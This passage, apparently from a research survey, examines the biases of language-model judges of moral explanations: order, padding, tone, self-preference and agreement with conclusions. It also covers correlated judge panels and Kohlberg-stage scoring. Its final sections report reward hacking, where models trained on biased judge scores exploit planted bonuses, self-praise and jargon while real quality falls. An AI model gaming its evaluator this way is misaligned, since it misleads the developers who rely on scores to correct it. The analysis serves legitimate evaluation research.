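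Texts that differ only in how well they weigh the same considerations would be a harder test for model judges, and for MoReBench's rubrics. Several ethicists would mark the texts independently, and researchers would check, as in BenGER, whether a judge could replace any one ethicist. The researchers would need to report results separately for cases where the ethicists disagree, because an average over all cases could hide that a judge matches only one side.

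## Experiments on the biases of model judges

Researchers can find some of a judge's faults without any human marks. Suppose a judge prefers the good rationale for Ana's case when it comes first and the empty one when the order is reversed. At least one of those choices is wrong, whichever rationale is better. Researchers can test any other feature that shouldn't matter in the same way, without agreeing on what good moral reasoning is. But most of these experiments used chat answers, exam solutions or medical advice, so their results apply to moral explanations only to the extent that judges treat them like those other texts.

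### Order and padding

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight model judges on 419 pairs of answers to general instructions. When they swapped the order of the two answers, the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32.0% of its choices, while four models from the company MiniMax changed 11.7–14.7%. More accurate judges changed fewer choices, with a correlation of −0.96 across the eight. They also added harmless filler to answers to measure verbosity bias, which was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

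Some of these flips are due to chance, because a judge may change its choice even when it gets exactly the same prompt twice. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measured this by sending every original prompt twice. The answer pairs came from maths and science questions and general chat, and one answer in each pair was known to be better. The ranges below cover five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

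| Change to the prompt | Choices that changed | Choices that changed on plain repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answers | 4–15% | 2–9% |
| Pad the worse answer | 1–4% | 0–3% |
| Pad the better answer | 13–20% | 0–3% |
| Rewrite either answer in an emotional tone | 29–40% | 0–3% |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 32–40% | 2–9% |
| State that most people prefer the worse answer | 3–15% | 2–9% |

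Qwen3.8-27B, for example, changed 15% of its choices when the order was swapped and 9% when the same question was repeated, so order accounts for about 6 percentage points. None of the five current models showed a larger effect, compared with 21 points for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Position bias has almost disappeared from current language model judges, at least on these tasks.

Order bias is still present in a cheaper kind of judge, the typed decision model, which outputs a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, but order changed up to 24% of their choices beyond what chance would explain, even though the prompt told every judge to ignore the order.

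The usual remedy for order bias is to ask in both orders and count a tie if the choices differ. This doubles the cost, which for Claude Sonnet 5.5 would rise from $7.28 to $14.56 per thousand comparisons. With typed decision models, averaging the probabilities from the two orders removes the bias by construction. Lukassen and colleagues found that this changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points.

The effect of padding has reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo often switched to the worse answer when that answer was padded. Current judges rarely do that, but they often stop choosing the better answer when it is padded. An evaluator who padded only the worse answers would conclude that the problem was solved. It is less clear that the new reaction is a bias, because both answers in these pairs were correct and the better one was mainly clearer, so padding may have removed much of its advantage.

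Longer answers still tend to do better when the extra length isn't just filler. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to each question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Some of that advantage may be deserved, because completeness was one of the five criteria. But the paper cites an experiment in which long answers kept their high scores even when researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

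Asking every writer for the same length, as in the test of MoReBench's judge, takes little effort, although a tight limit may make writers leave out good reasons. Another remedy is to have the judge reason before it chooses. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), this made judges' choices 5 to 12 points more consistent on a set of difficult chat answers, depending on the bias tested. However, the judge then has to generate more text, and generating text is most of the cost of an ordinary model judge.

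*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested the effect of order on moral text, but on a much easier task than deciding whether an explanation gives good reasons. Judges from the Claude Opus and GPT families read answers to moral questions and reported which side each answer took. Across more than 2,200 cases per judge, swapping the order of the options never changed the reported side to the opposite one.

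### Tone and wording

Tone had one of the largest effects in Lukassen and colleagues' experiment. When they used versions of the answers rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the five current language models changed about a third of their choices. Typed decision models were affected just as badly. A typical one's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer had the emotional tone.

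Part of this may be justified. Emotional language can make an explanation of a sum less clear, and clarity separated the better answers from the worse. But some emotion can be appropriate in a moral explanation. For example, "Her friend was left alone with a van full of boxes, and Ana went dancing!" conveys a relevant fact in an angry tone. A fair test on moral text would keep the facts and the clarity fixed and change only the tone.

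A possible remedy is to have another model rewrite every text in a neutral tone before the judge sees it. This adds one model call per text, and someone would have to check that the rewriting doesn't add or remove reasons.

Judges can also penalize writers for their style. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two older open-weight models on student work and found that informal language and non-native phrasing lowered grades for essays but barely affected grades for mathematics. The paper suggests limiting automated grading to objective subjects until better remedies exist. Moral rationales are much more like essays than mathematics, so such a judge would likely underrate the misspelled rationale for Ana's case, even though it gives two relevant reasons.

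Current judges also respond to substance. When the better answer contained broken reasoning, the five models switched to the other answer in 89–97% of cases. However, these were maths and science questions, where a broken step is a definite error, and few moral arguments have flaws that clear.

### Self-preference

A model that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may really be the best. Ansari and colleagues separated the two by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer, without knowing who wrote it. For each answer, they calculated

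$$B = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \ne \text{own}} r_k - r_{\text{own}}$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank from the model that wrote the answer and the $r_k$ are the ranks from the other seven. If a model ranks its own answer second and the others rank it fourth on average, $B$ is 2. The quality of the answer cancels out because everyone ranks the same text.

All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average out of a possible seven. The table shows four of them.

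| Judge | Places by which it favored its own answers | Comparisons in which it ranked its own answer higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The last column would be misleading on its own. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, but the other judges mostly agreed. The Qwen models seldom ranked their own answers highly, but they still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

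The effect became only slightly smaller when the researchers revealed who had written each answer, falling from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions, so brand loyalty doesn't explain it. Removing the five scoring criteria also made little difference. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) suggests that the cause is familiarity. It measured perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict the words of a text, and found that judges overrated low-perplexity text whether or not they had written it. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model. If this holds for moral text, the fluent, empty rationale about friendship would have an advantage over one that makes an unusual but good point.

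A judge may also share the writing model's view of what makes an answer good. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol might value precise dosages, so it includes them when writing and rewards them when judging. Ansari and colleagues can't yet tell whether the judge or the outsiders are right about such answers, because their physician review is unfinished.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) includes human ratings of feedback on students' work. Its model judge rated model-written feedback higher than human raters did, and rated feedback from teaching assistants lower. This shows a preference for machine-written text over human text, but not whether the judge would also favor its own feedback over another model's.

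Not every study finds self-preference. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) found that none of five judges met their criterion for favoring its own model family when scoring two small models that coach dental hygiene students. But they had trained both small models on text written by Claude, which may have erased much of each family's style. The judges also scored each answer separately on coarse scales, which can hide small preferences that a ranking would reveal.

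Excluding a model from judging its own answers is the obvious remedy, but it isn't enough. In Ansari and colleagues' study, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average covers both a model's view of its own answers, $e$, and its view of its sibling's, $s$, each compared with the view from other families. The figure of 1.22 compares a model with all seven others, one of which is the sibling. If both averages weight every comparison equally,

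$$\frac{e+s}{2} = 1.27, \qquad e - \frac{s}{7} = 1.22$$

which gives $e \approx 1.39$ and $s \approx 1.16$. A sibling therefore favors an answer almost as much as its author does, and evaluators should exclude the whole family. This costs little when they are comparing two or three developers' models, but it becomes difficult when every major developer is in the comparison. Rubrics aren't a reliable alternative, because another study that Ansari and colleagues cite found self-preference even with objective yes-or-no criteria.

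None of these studies used moral explanations. For those, a judge's scores could be biased more by moral views it shares with the model it grades than by a shared style, since models tend to give different moral reasons than people do. A judge whose own explanations rarely mention promise-keeping may not lower its score for a rationale that leaves it out.

### Why larger panels help so little

A majority vote of several judges can be more accurate than a single judge if their errors are independent. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three judges and 83.7% with five. But adding votes can't correct an error the judges share, such as the three judges' preference for solemn language in the earlier example.

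Yang and colleagues model this by giving each comparison its own probability $q$ that a vote will be right. If $p$ is the average accuracy and $\rho$ the correlation between errors, $q$ follows a beta distribution:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

When $\rho$ is high, most values of $q$ are close to 0 or 1, so the judge is either nearly always right about a comparison or nearly always wrong. Three votes produce a correct majority with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$ on each comparison. With $p = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.7$, the average of $q^2$ is 0.6370 and the average of $q^3$ is 0.6033, so the panel's accuracy is

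$$3 \times 0.6370 - 2 \times 0.6033 \approx 0.704$$

| Votes | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 70.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70.8% |

Five votes cost five times as much as one and add about half a point of accuracy. The correlation of 0.7 is realistic, because repeated votes had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges. On the 419 pairs, predictions of the panels' accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 points when they assumed independence, compared with 0.8 points when they used the formula with correlated errors.

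Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. Lukassen and colleagues' results suggest that this is because some texts are hard for any model to judge. The prompts that made language models change their choices were largely the same ones that affected typed decision models, with a correlation of 0.95.

Evaluators should therefore estimate the correlation between the judges' errors before paying for a large panel, which they can do with a few hundred comparisons that people have already marked. If the correlation is high, the money is better spent on human raters, whose mistakes are less likely to match the models'. For moral explanations, evaluators also need to decide whose marks define an error, because the same panel's correlation could differ depending on which group of ethicists marked the comparisons.

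### Does a judge favor conclusions it shares?

In judging moral explanations, the most serious bias would be rating reasoning higher because the judge agrees with its conclusion. A developer who trained models on such scores would teach them to reach the judge's verdicts, while believing that the scores rewarded good reasons. No experiment seems to have tested this directly on moral explanations, although several have tested something similar.

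Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas and rules of conduct. Each of five models, now outdated, wrote a short case for each side, and another copy of the same model judged the two cases. The models often answered that the matter was debatable when asked the questions directly, but they declared far fewer ties as judges.

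This isn't yet evidence of bias, because one case may have been better argued. The measure also records how often a judge takes a side, not whether the judge holds that view. When the judges scored each case separately, they often gave both sides the same mark. Radharapu and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the judges put the quality of the reasoning before the position. On moral dilemmas, separate scoring made some judges more neutral and others less.

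Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four models argue about 145 questions, drawn mostly from collections of moral dilemmas, before a fifth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The judge picked the same side of a question in 78–86% of repeated trials, depending on the format, regardless of which models were arguing. Coin flips would produce about 58–64%. The researchers suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role, but they didn't measure those beliefs, and the judge may have favored one side because it was easier to defend.

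The paper measured the debaters' beliefs and found that models won more often when they argued for what they believed. It attributes this to the debaters, but the judge's own views could equally explain it. Models often share moral views, so the judge may usually have agreed with the side the debater believed.

Another of the study's results suggests the opposite. GPT-5-chat compared arguments by the same model for and against the writer's own view, and it consistently rated those against that view as clearer and more relevant. If GPT-5-chat shared the writers' views, it gave higher ratings to arguments whose conclusions it disagreed with. A judge's opinion might affect which side it picks as the winner of a debate but not how clear it finds an argument. Carro and colleagues do not settle how much a judge's beliefs influence its ratings of specific qualities.

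Studies of political arguments add some indirect evidence. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models arguments about oil drilling and the DREAM Act, an immigration bill. Earlier research had classified these arguments as strong or weak, but most models' ratings did not reliably follow that classification. The models' own opinions could explain this, as could noise or different criteria for a strong argument.

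*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) reports that models also rate an argument differently when its source is named, and that the difference depends on the position the argument supports. Prominent cases include a national-security argument attributed to the antiwar group CODEPINK. In some of their explanations, the models rated the argument as weaker because the source seemed unlikely to make it. Hiding the source is an easy remedy, but a judge's own view of the conclusion can't be hidden in the same way.

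Automated searches can suggest further biases to test. *BiasScope* (2026) works towards detecting judges' biases automatically. Its initial list for the small model Llama 3.1 8B includes confirmation bias (a preference for information that fits existing beliefs) and moral licensing (in which past good deeds seem to excuse bad ones). These labels are hypotheses that need testing. For moral licensing, a researcher could add an irrelevant good deed to Ana's story, such as a donation to charity, and check whether the judge gives a higher score to a rationale that excuses her.

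#### An experiment with matched essays

To test agreement bias directly, researchers would first ask each judge for its verdict on a hundred dilemmas, several times and in different wordings, and keep the dilemmas on which its verdict is stable. They would do this in separate conversations, before the judge sees any essays, because a good essay might change its verdict.

Ethicists would then write two essays for each dilemma, with opposite conclusions but similar length, tone and number of considerations. Some of these pairs could come from the opposing essays written for MoReBench. Each judge would grade every essay separately, with no information about its author.

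No two essays are perfectly matched, so the test needs judges that disagree. Suppose Judge A holds that Ana acted wrongly and gives 8 out of 10 to the essay condemning her and 6 to the one defending her. Judge B holds that she did nothing wrong and gives both essays 7. Let $q$ be how much better the condemning essay is, and $b$ the advantage that each judge gives to the essay it agrees with. Then

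$$q + b = 8 - 6 = 2, \qquad q - b = 7 - 7 = 0$$

so $q = 1$ and $b = 1$. Judge A's marks alone couldn't distinguish a better essay from a biased judge, and Judge B's marks look perfectly neutral although B is just as biased. The calculation assumes that both judges have the same bias, so researchers would need many dilemmas, with each judge on the condemning side in some and the defending side in others.

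Whether a lower score suggests bias also depends on the criterion. Suppose a judge, when asked directly, answers that a promise still binds someone who is offered a chance to go to a concert. This could justify a lower score for an essay that denies it if the criterion is whether the premises are acceptable, but not if the criterion is clarity, relevance or whether the conclusion follows. Researchers could make the test stricter by planting the same flaw in both essays, such as a missing step, and checking whether judges overlook it more often in the essay that matches their own answer.

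Running the judges would be cheap. If five judges each graded two essays per dilemma three times, 100 dilemmas would require 3,000 grades. That would cost about $22 at Claude Sonnet 5.5's price per judgment in Lukassen and colleagues' test, though grading essays would cost more than grading the shorter answers used there. Most of the expense would be the ethicists' time. Finding disagreement among the models may be harder, because leading models often reach the same verdicts. Assigning views to the judges would create disagreement, but a judge may treat an assigned view differently from its own.

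If the bias is real, evaluators could have two judges with opposite verdicts grade each essay and average their marks. In the example, the averages are 7.5 and 6.5, which matches the true difference of one point. This method doubles the amount of grading, and it fails on questions where people disagree but all the available judges reach the same verdict.

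## Whether high scores reward reasoning or style

When a developer trains a model on a judge's scores, the model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards. A judge's preference for solemn language might lower a good rationale's benchmark score by a few points, but in training it can shape every answer the model gives. Two studies from 2026 test whether high scores for moral argument reflect good reasoning or only a style that sounds like it. One trained a model on such scores, and the other scored the moral language of existing models.

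### A model that judges its own arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tested whether a model that learns to argue better will also judge better. They trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B.

They first needed dilemmas with no easy way out. A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, extracted 185 candidates from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. It also translated each one into logic, with a premise $P$ for the situation and formulas $D_1$ and $D_2$ for two competing duties. A solver, which is a program that works out whether formulas can all be true together, then checked three conditions:

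$$P \wedge D_1 \text{ possible}, \qquad P \wedge D_2 \text{ possible}, \qquad P \wedge D_1 \wedge D_2 \text{ impossible}$$

If Ana had also promised her brother that she would go to the concert with him, her case would pass, because she could keep either promise but not both. The solver can't determine which promise matters more. Of the 185 candidates, 156 passed, and the researchers paired each with five ethical theories to get 780 prompts.

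Training repeated these steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, all arguing from the assigned theory.
2. The same model compares all 28 pairs of answers in both orders, which takes 56 judgments. It goes through the fifteen dimensions of the Wachsmuth taxonomy, then outputs a preference for logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality. Only the overall preference affects training.
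3. If the preference changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
4. A statistical model converts the wins, losses and ties into a strength $s_i$ for each answer.
5. The training program subtracts a length penalty, then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The statistical model extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu e^{s_j}}, \qquad \nu > 1$$

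With $\nu = 2$, two equally strong answers each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. The reward for an answer of length $\ell_i$ is

$$r_i = s_i - 0.3 \times \frac{\ell_i - \bar{\ell}}{\sigma_\ell}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the average and standard deviation of the eight lengths. This penalty only compares an answer with the others in its group. If all eight double in length, every penalty stays the same. During training, the average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words.

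### How well the judge tells arguments apart

Before training, the researchers tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments about 15 controversial topics. For 66.5% of the pairs, it chose the same argument regardless of which came first, and in 78.5% of those it chose the argument that people had rated higher. It therefore chose the higher-rated argument in both orders for about 52% of all pairs. The 31B model's consistent choices were only slightly more accurate (80.4%), but it chose consistently for 89.3% of the pairs.

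The small judge's accuracy depended heavily on how far apart the human ratings were. It was right 93.3% of the time when the ratings, which ran from 0 to 1, differed by more than 0.75, and 55.0% when they differed by 0.25 or less. Some of the errors on close pairs may be due to noise in the human ratings, since different raters could easily reverse a small gap. But close pairs matter most in training, because eight answers by one model to one prompt are probably more alike than arguments by different people.

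Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, showed mathematically why mistakes about the best answers do the most damage. Suppose a judge's scores for a model's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Training of the usual kind multiplies the probability of an answer with score $u$ by an amount proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger training. With $\beta = 0.2$, the share of the trained model's answers that come from the top-scoring tenth is

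$$\frac{e^{5} - e^{4.5}}{e^{5} - 1} \approx 0.40$$

and only 8% come from the lower half. A judge that recognizes bad arguments but confuses good ones with excellent ones could do well on most tests and still fail on the answers that training favors.

*The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) reports that crowdworkers judged whether someone preparing a speech would use the argument as it stood, so the human ratings also measured something other than moral soundness. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), which introduced the ratings, found that effectiveness and global relevance were the best indicators of overall quality. A judge that matched these ratings perfectly would be good at finding arguments people could use in a speech, including ones with bad moral premises.

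Results on human-written arguments also didn't predict what the judge would reward in training. On those arguments, its overall preference matched its preference for rhetoric most often. On the model's own answers, its overall preference correlated most strongly with its preference for dialectic (a rank correlation of 0.94), then logic (0.68), then rhetoric (0.53). This could mean the judge rewarded answers that deal with objections, but all four preferences come from the same judge and may partly reflect one general impression.

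### What the training changed

Each dilemma came up twice in training, so De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues could compare earlier and later answers to the same prompts. The use of "must" and "should" increased under all five theories, by between 24% (Kantian prompts) and 49% (care ethics). The use of "because" fell by 22–29% under four of the five, and "though" and "even if" also became rarer. To give an invented example, an earlier answer about Ana might read, "She should have helped, because her friend had no time to find anyone else, though some notice is better than none." A later answer might be firmer but give less of a reason, as in "Ana must keep her promise. Thus she should return the ticket."

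The reward seems to have caused this change. Of the style features measured, the reward most strongly favored "must" and "should". The novels contributed little to the change, since a model trained on machine-written dilemmas developed most of the same style.

The researchers then used three tests that they had kept out of training. MoralChoice presents a choice between two actions, ELEPHANT uses posts from people who want advice on everyday conflicts, and this version of MORABLES gives a fable and five options for its moral.

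| Test result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with the order of the options (ambiguous MoralChoice cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect (ELEPHANT) | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict (ELEPHANT) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing (ELEPHANT) | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral (MORABLES) | 56.5% | 53.4% |

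The third row would cover a model that tells Ana she did nothing wrong in a quarrel, then tells her friend the same when the friend describes it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) argues that favoring both sides requires inconsistent judgments. That is true unless neither person is at fault. To illustrate framing, *ELEPHANT* (2025) describes a user who was almost hit by a car and asks how to become more fearless. A model accepts the framing if it only offers tips, and challenges it if it suggests the fear is reasonable.

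The trained model was more decisive, and the order of the options affected it less than half as often, but it was no less likely to accept the user's version of events. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and that the easiest premise to use is the one in the prompt. They haven't tested this explanation.

Another of their results shows how easy it is to gain this kind of consistency. They put four randomly chosen worked examples into the original model's prompt, without training it. Verdict changes due to order fell from 14.3% to 4.3%, but acceptance of the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 81.4%. Someone who checked only for order effects would have chosen this version over both the original and the trained model.

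The evidence that moral judgment failed to improve is weaker than the evidence on order. In the table, each version of the model scored its own replies for framing, so the judge changed along with the replies. A fixed 31B judge also found that more replies accepted the framing, up from 54.3% to 58.6%, but it barely agreed with the models' own scoring on which replies did so (a kappa of about 0.1). *FIGS* (2026) reports that ELEPHANT's framing scorer also flags many correct replies. The drop on fables is statistically clear (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8 points), but choosing the moral of a story partly tests reading comprehension. Every training run rewarded argument quality, so the drop could be a side effect of training a small model on any narrow task.

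Nobody rated the trained model's arguments, which is the most important gap. The arguments may have improved while the judgments didn't, which would count against the idea that arguing well leads to judging well. Or they may only have become more emphatic, in which case the judge failed and the idea remains untested. Ethicists could help settle this by comparing a few hundred earlier and later answers blind.

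The study also covers only one small model, trained once in each setup and always with itself as the judge. A fixed judge of 31 billion parameters, whose preference changed much less often when the order changed, might have rewarded something else. The four source novels are all nineteenth-century Western works, although the machine-written dilemmas led to much the same results. Still, the study shows that a model can become more consistent without improving on other tests of moral judgment.

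### Kohlberg's stages as a score

The other study used an older scale, developed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. He held that people's moral reasoning develops through six stages, and he assigned a stage based on the reasons people gave for a choice, not the choice itself. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) had already applied his theory to language models. The six invented reasons in the table below all support the same verdict on Ana's case.

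| Stage | Basis of the reasoning | Why Ana should keep her promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obedience and punishment | Her friend will shout at her if she doesn't. |
| 2 | Self-interest and exchange | She'll want help when she moves herself. |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | A good friend wouldn't cancel. |
| 4 | Law, duty and social order | If people broke promises freely, nobody could plan anything. |
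| 5 | Social contract and rights | Her friend has a right to rely on an agreement they both made freely. |
| 6 | Universal principles | Everyone's plans deserve the respect she would want for her own. |

Kohlberg called the last two stages of moral development post-conventional. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six well-known dilemmas to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. Each model answered in three ways: directly, after step-by-step reasoning, and in the role of a moral philosopher. Model judges then assigned one of Kohlberg's stages to each of more than 600 responses.

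Stage 5 accounted for 55% of responses and Stage 6 for 31%, or 86% in total. The smallest model, with eight billion parameters, averaged 5.17. Averages for the six dilemmas ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61, and those for the three types of prompt from 5.20 to 5.61. The paper's figures for Stage 4 are inconsistent, though high stages dominate either way. A chart of results by model shows Stage 4 responses from only two models, at about 11% each, which would make the overall share about 2%, not the 10% reported elsewhere in the paper.

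Kasat and colleagues call their interpretation "moral ventriloquism". On this view, training on human preferences and written principles teaches models the vocabulary of mature moral reasoning, such as dignity, rights and universal principles, without the development that this language normally reflects in people. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) attributes a similar worry to Haas and colleagues, who use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it.

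### Other explanations for the high stages

The judge models may give high scores for vocabulary. All three gave similar average stages (5.35 to 5.47), but judges with similar training can share mistakes, and no person scored the responses. Human scoring of Kohlberg interviews is much stricter. In *Mode of Effective Connectivity within a Putative Neural Network Differentiates Moral Cognitions*, two experienced scorers used a standard manual and reached reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.88. Their scale ended at Stage 5, while the judge models placed nearly a third of the responses above that stage.

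Researchers could test whether judges score reasoning or vocabulary by giving them sentences in which the two don't match. "Respect for her own dignity demands that Ana avoid her friend's anger" is a Stage 1 reason in Stage 6 vocabulary. "You can't treat people like that, whoever they are" is roughly a Stage 6 reason in simple vocabulary. If judges place the first sentence at a higher stage than the second, they are scoring the vocabulary.

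The dilemmas are also famous. In one of them, Kohlberg's own, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that he can't afford and that might save his dying wife. Reference works print sample answers for every stage, so a model may have seen a Stage 6 answer many times. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, found that models readily recognized such dilemmas, and all eight judged the theft justified. The models also placed most of their own reasoning at Stages 5 and 6. The researchers suggest that this may reflect skill with the vocabulary, and that classic dilemmas may prompt well-rehearsed summaries. This partly supports the ventriloquism reading, but only for familiar cases.

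Psychologists have long disputed whether the top stages represent the best reasoning. Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that Kohlberg's scoring favored arguments from principle over arguments about relationships. In Ana's case, pointing out that her friend will be alone with the boxes could score at a lower stage than appealing to universal respect. *The Moral Development of the Child* cites a review of 45 studies in 27 countries, which concluded that the stages up to about 4 could be regarded as universal. The psychologist John Gibbs removed the post-conventional stages from his revised theory because he found them inconsistent across cultures, according to *Sociomoral Reasoning in Adults with ADHD*.

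The comparison with humans is doubtful too. Kasat and colleagues place about 50% of people at Stage 4 and 20% at Stages 5 and 6. For these values they cite the general developmental literature and the Moral Machine experiment, which collected people's choices about self-driving cars but not their reasons. Other figures are roughly similar, though. Kohlberg estimated that 20–25% of adults reach the post-conventional level, according to *Out of sight out of mind*, and *Moral judgement among university students in Ica* found that about 16% of 157 students in Peru did. Models clearly do use more high-stage language than most people.

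A model's higher scores aren't in themselves evidence of empty rhetoric. A philosopher's essays would also score far above the average adult's, and nobody would conclude that the philosopher was only imitating moral reasoning. Models never went through childhood, so there is little reason to expect their stages of moral reasoning to follow the human pattern, even if they reason well.

#### Two stronger claims

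Kasat and colleagues support their reading with two further results. One is that the models' stages were almost the same for every dilemma, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of consistency) above 0.90. But the calculation treats models as subjects and dilemmas as raters, so a high value means that the same models score higher on every dilemma, not that each model responds to every dilemma in the same way. The narrow range of averages is better evidence, though two responses at the same stage can give completely different reasons. The models' choices did vary, since they almost always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas but almost always followed it in the one about a doctor telling the truth.

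The other result is "moral decoupling", in which a model gives high-stage reasons for a lower-stage action. It was most common in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, though reasons and actions were strongly associated across all the models. A model whose reasons don't support its choice has a serious problem. But Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and people can defend either choice at any stage. In one of the paper's charts, breaking the rule is the action expected of post-conventional reasoning. By that standard, a model that tells Ana to keep her promise out of respect for her friend would count as inconsistent, even though its reason supports its advice. A better method would be to have people read each response and decide whether the reasons favor the action.

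The evidence that training on human preferences causes the high stages is also mixed. Kasat and colleagues point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that presumably had less moral training, and report that it used a sparser moral vocabulary and scored lower. The vocabulary fits their account, but the model's average stage was 5.33, close to the average of all 13 models and higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general model of similar size.

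The study shows that model judges assign high Kohlberg stages to almost anything a current chat model writes about a famous dilemma. The stage is a poor measure of quality because it barely separates a model with eight billion parameters from one with hundreds of billions. It is still unclear whether the reasoning behind the language is sound.

### Optimizing an imperfect score

A score that partly rewards style can still help select answers with better reasoning. Suppose a judge's score depends only on reasoning and style, which vary independently, and all three are normally distributed. If the score's correlation with reasoning is 0.6, its correlation with style is 0.8, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If a developer generates a hundred answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. The answer's reasoning will be better than average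 by about 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 standard deviations, and its style will differ from average by about 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 standard deviations in the direction the judge favors.

Reasoning improves, but style changes more. With stronger optimization, higher scores can stop indicating higher quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing against an imperfect reward can eventually lower performance on a better one, as summarized in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This happened both when they trained a model and when they only selected the highest-scoring of many outputs.

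In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to observe reward hacking. They trained a small model on the judge's ordinary score plus a fixed bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as praising its own answer. In six of eight setups, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. The model scored 42.8 on a medical benchmark before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

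The model found a planted bias sooner when the feature already tended to occur in good answers. Tests of judges can miss this kind of bias. In moral writing, "must" and "should" may well occur more often in good answers than in poor ones. If so, a judge that rewards these words will agree with human ratings of existing texts, but it will stop agreeing once a model has learned to add the words without the reasons.

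Similar failures have occurred with legal and technical explanations:

- Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, rewarded a model for citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the answers filled the length limit before reaching a conclusion.
- In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer learned to begin every rationale with boilerplate full of the judge's favorite terms. The judge had matched human labels 80% of the time on the small set used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set.

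The first of these rewards was deliberately crude, and few developers would use it. The second is closer to normal practice because its designers had checked the judge's assessments against people's, and they still overestimated the judge.

In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models using MoReBench's moral rubrics as rewards, with a small judge that imitated GPT-5's marks. The best method raised one model's score from 0.37 to 0.67. Because the same benchmark supplied both the reward and the score, the gain could reflect better moral reasoning or a habit of mentioning whatever rubrics usually ask for. They also found that high-scoring moral answers were more alike than high-scoring answers to mathematics problems, and concluded that moral training doesn't need methods that preserve variety. But the similarity may come from the rubrics. If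 they all reward an answer that lists the people affected and weighs two values, the best-scoring answers will resemble each other even when many other good answers exist.

### What a score must survive before training

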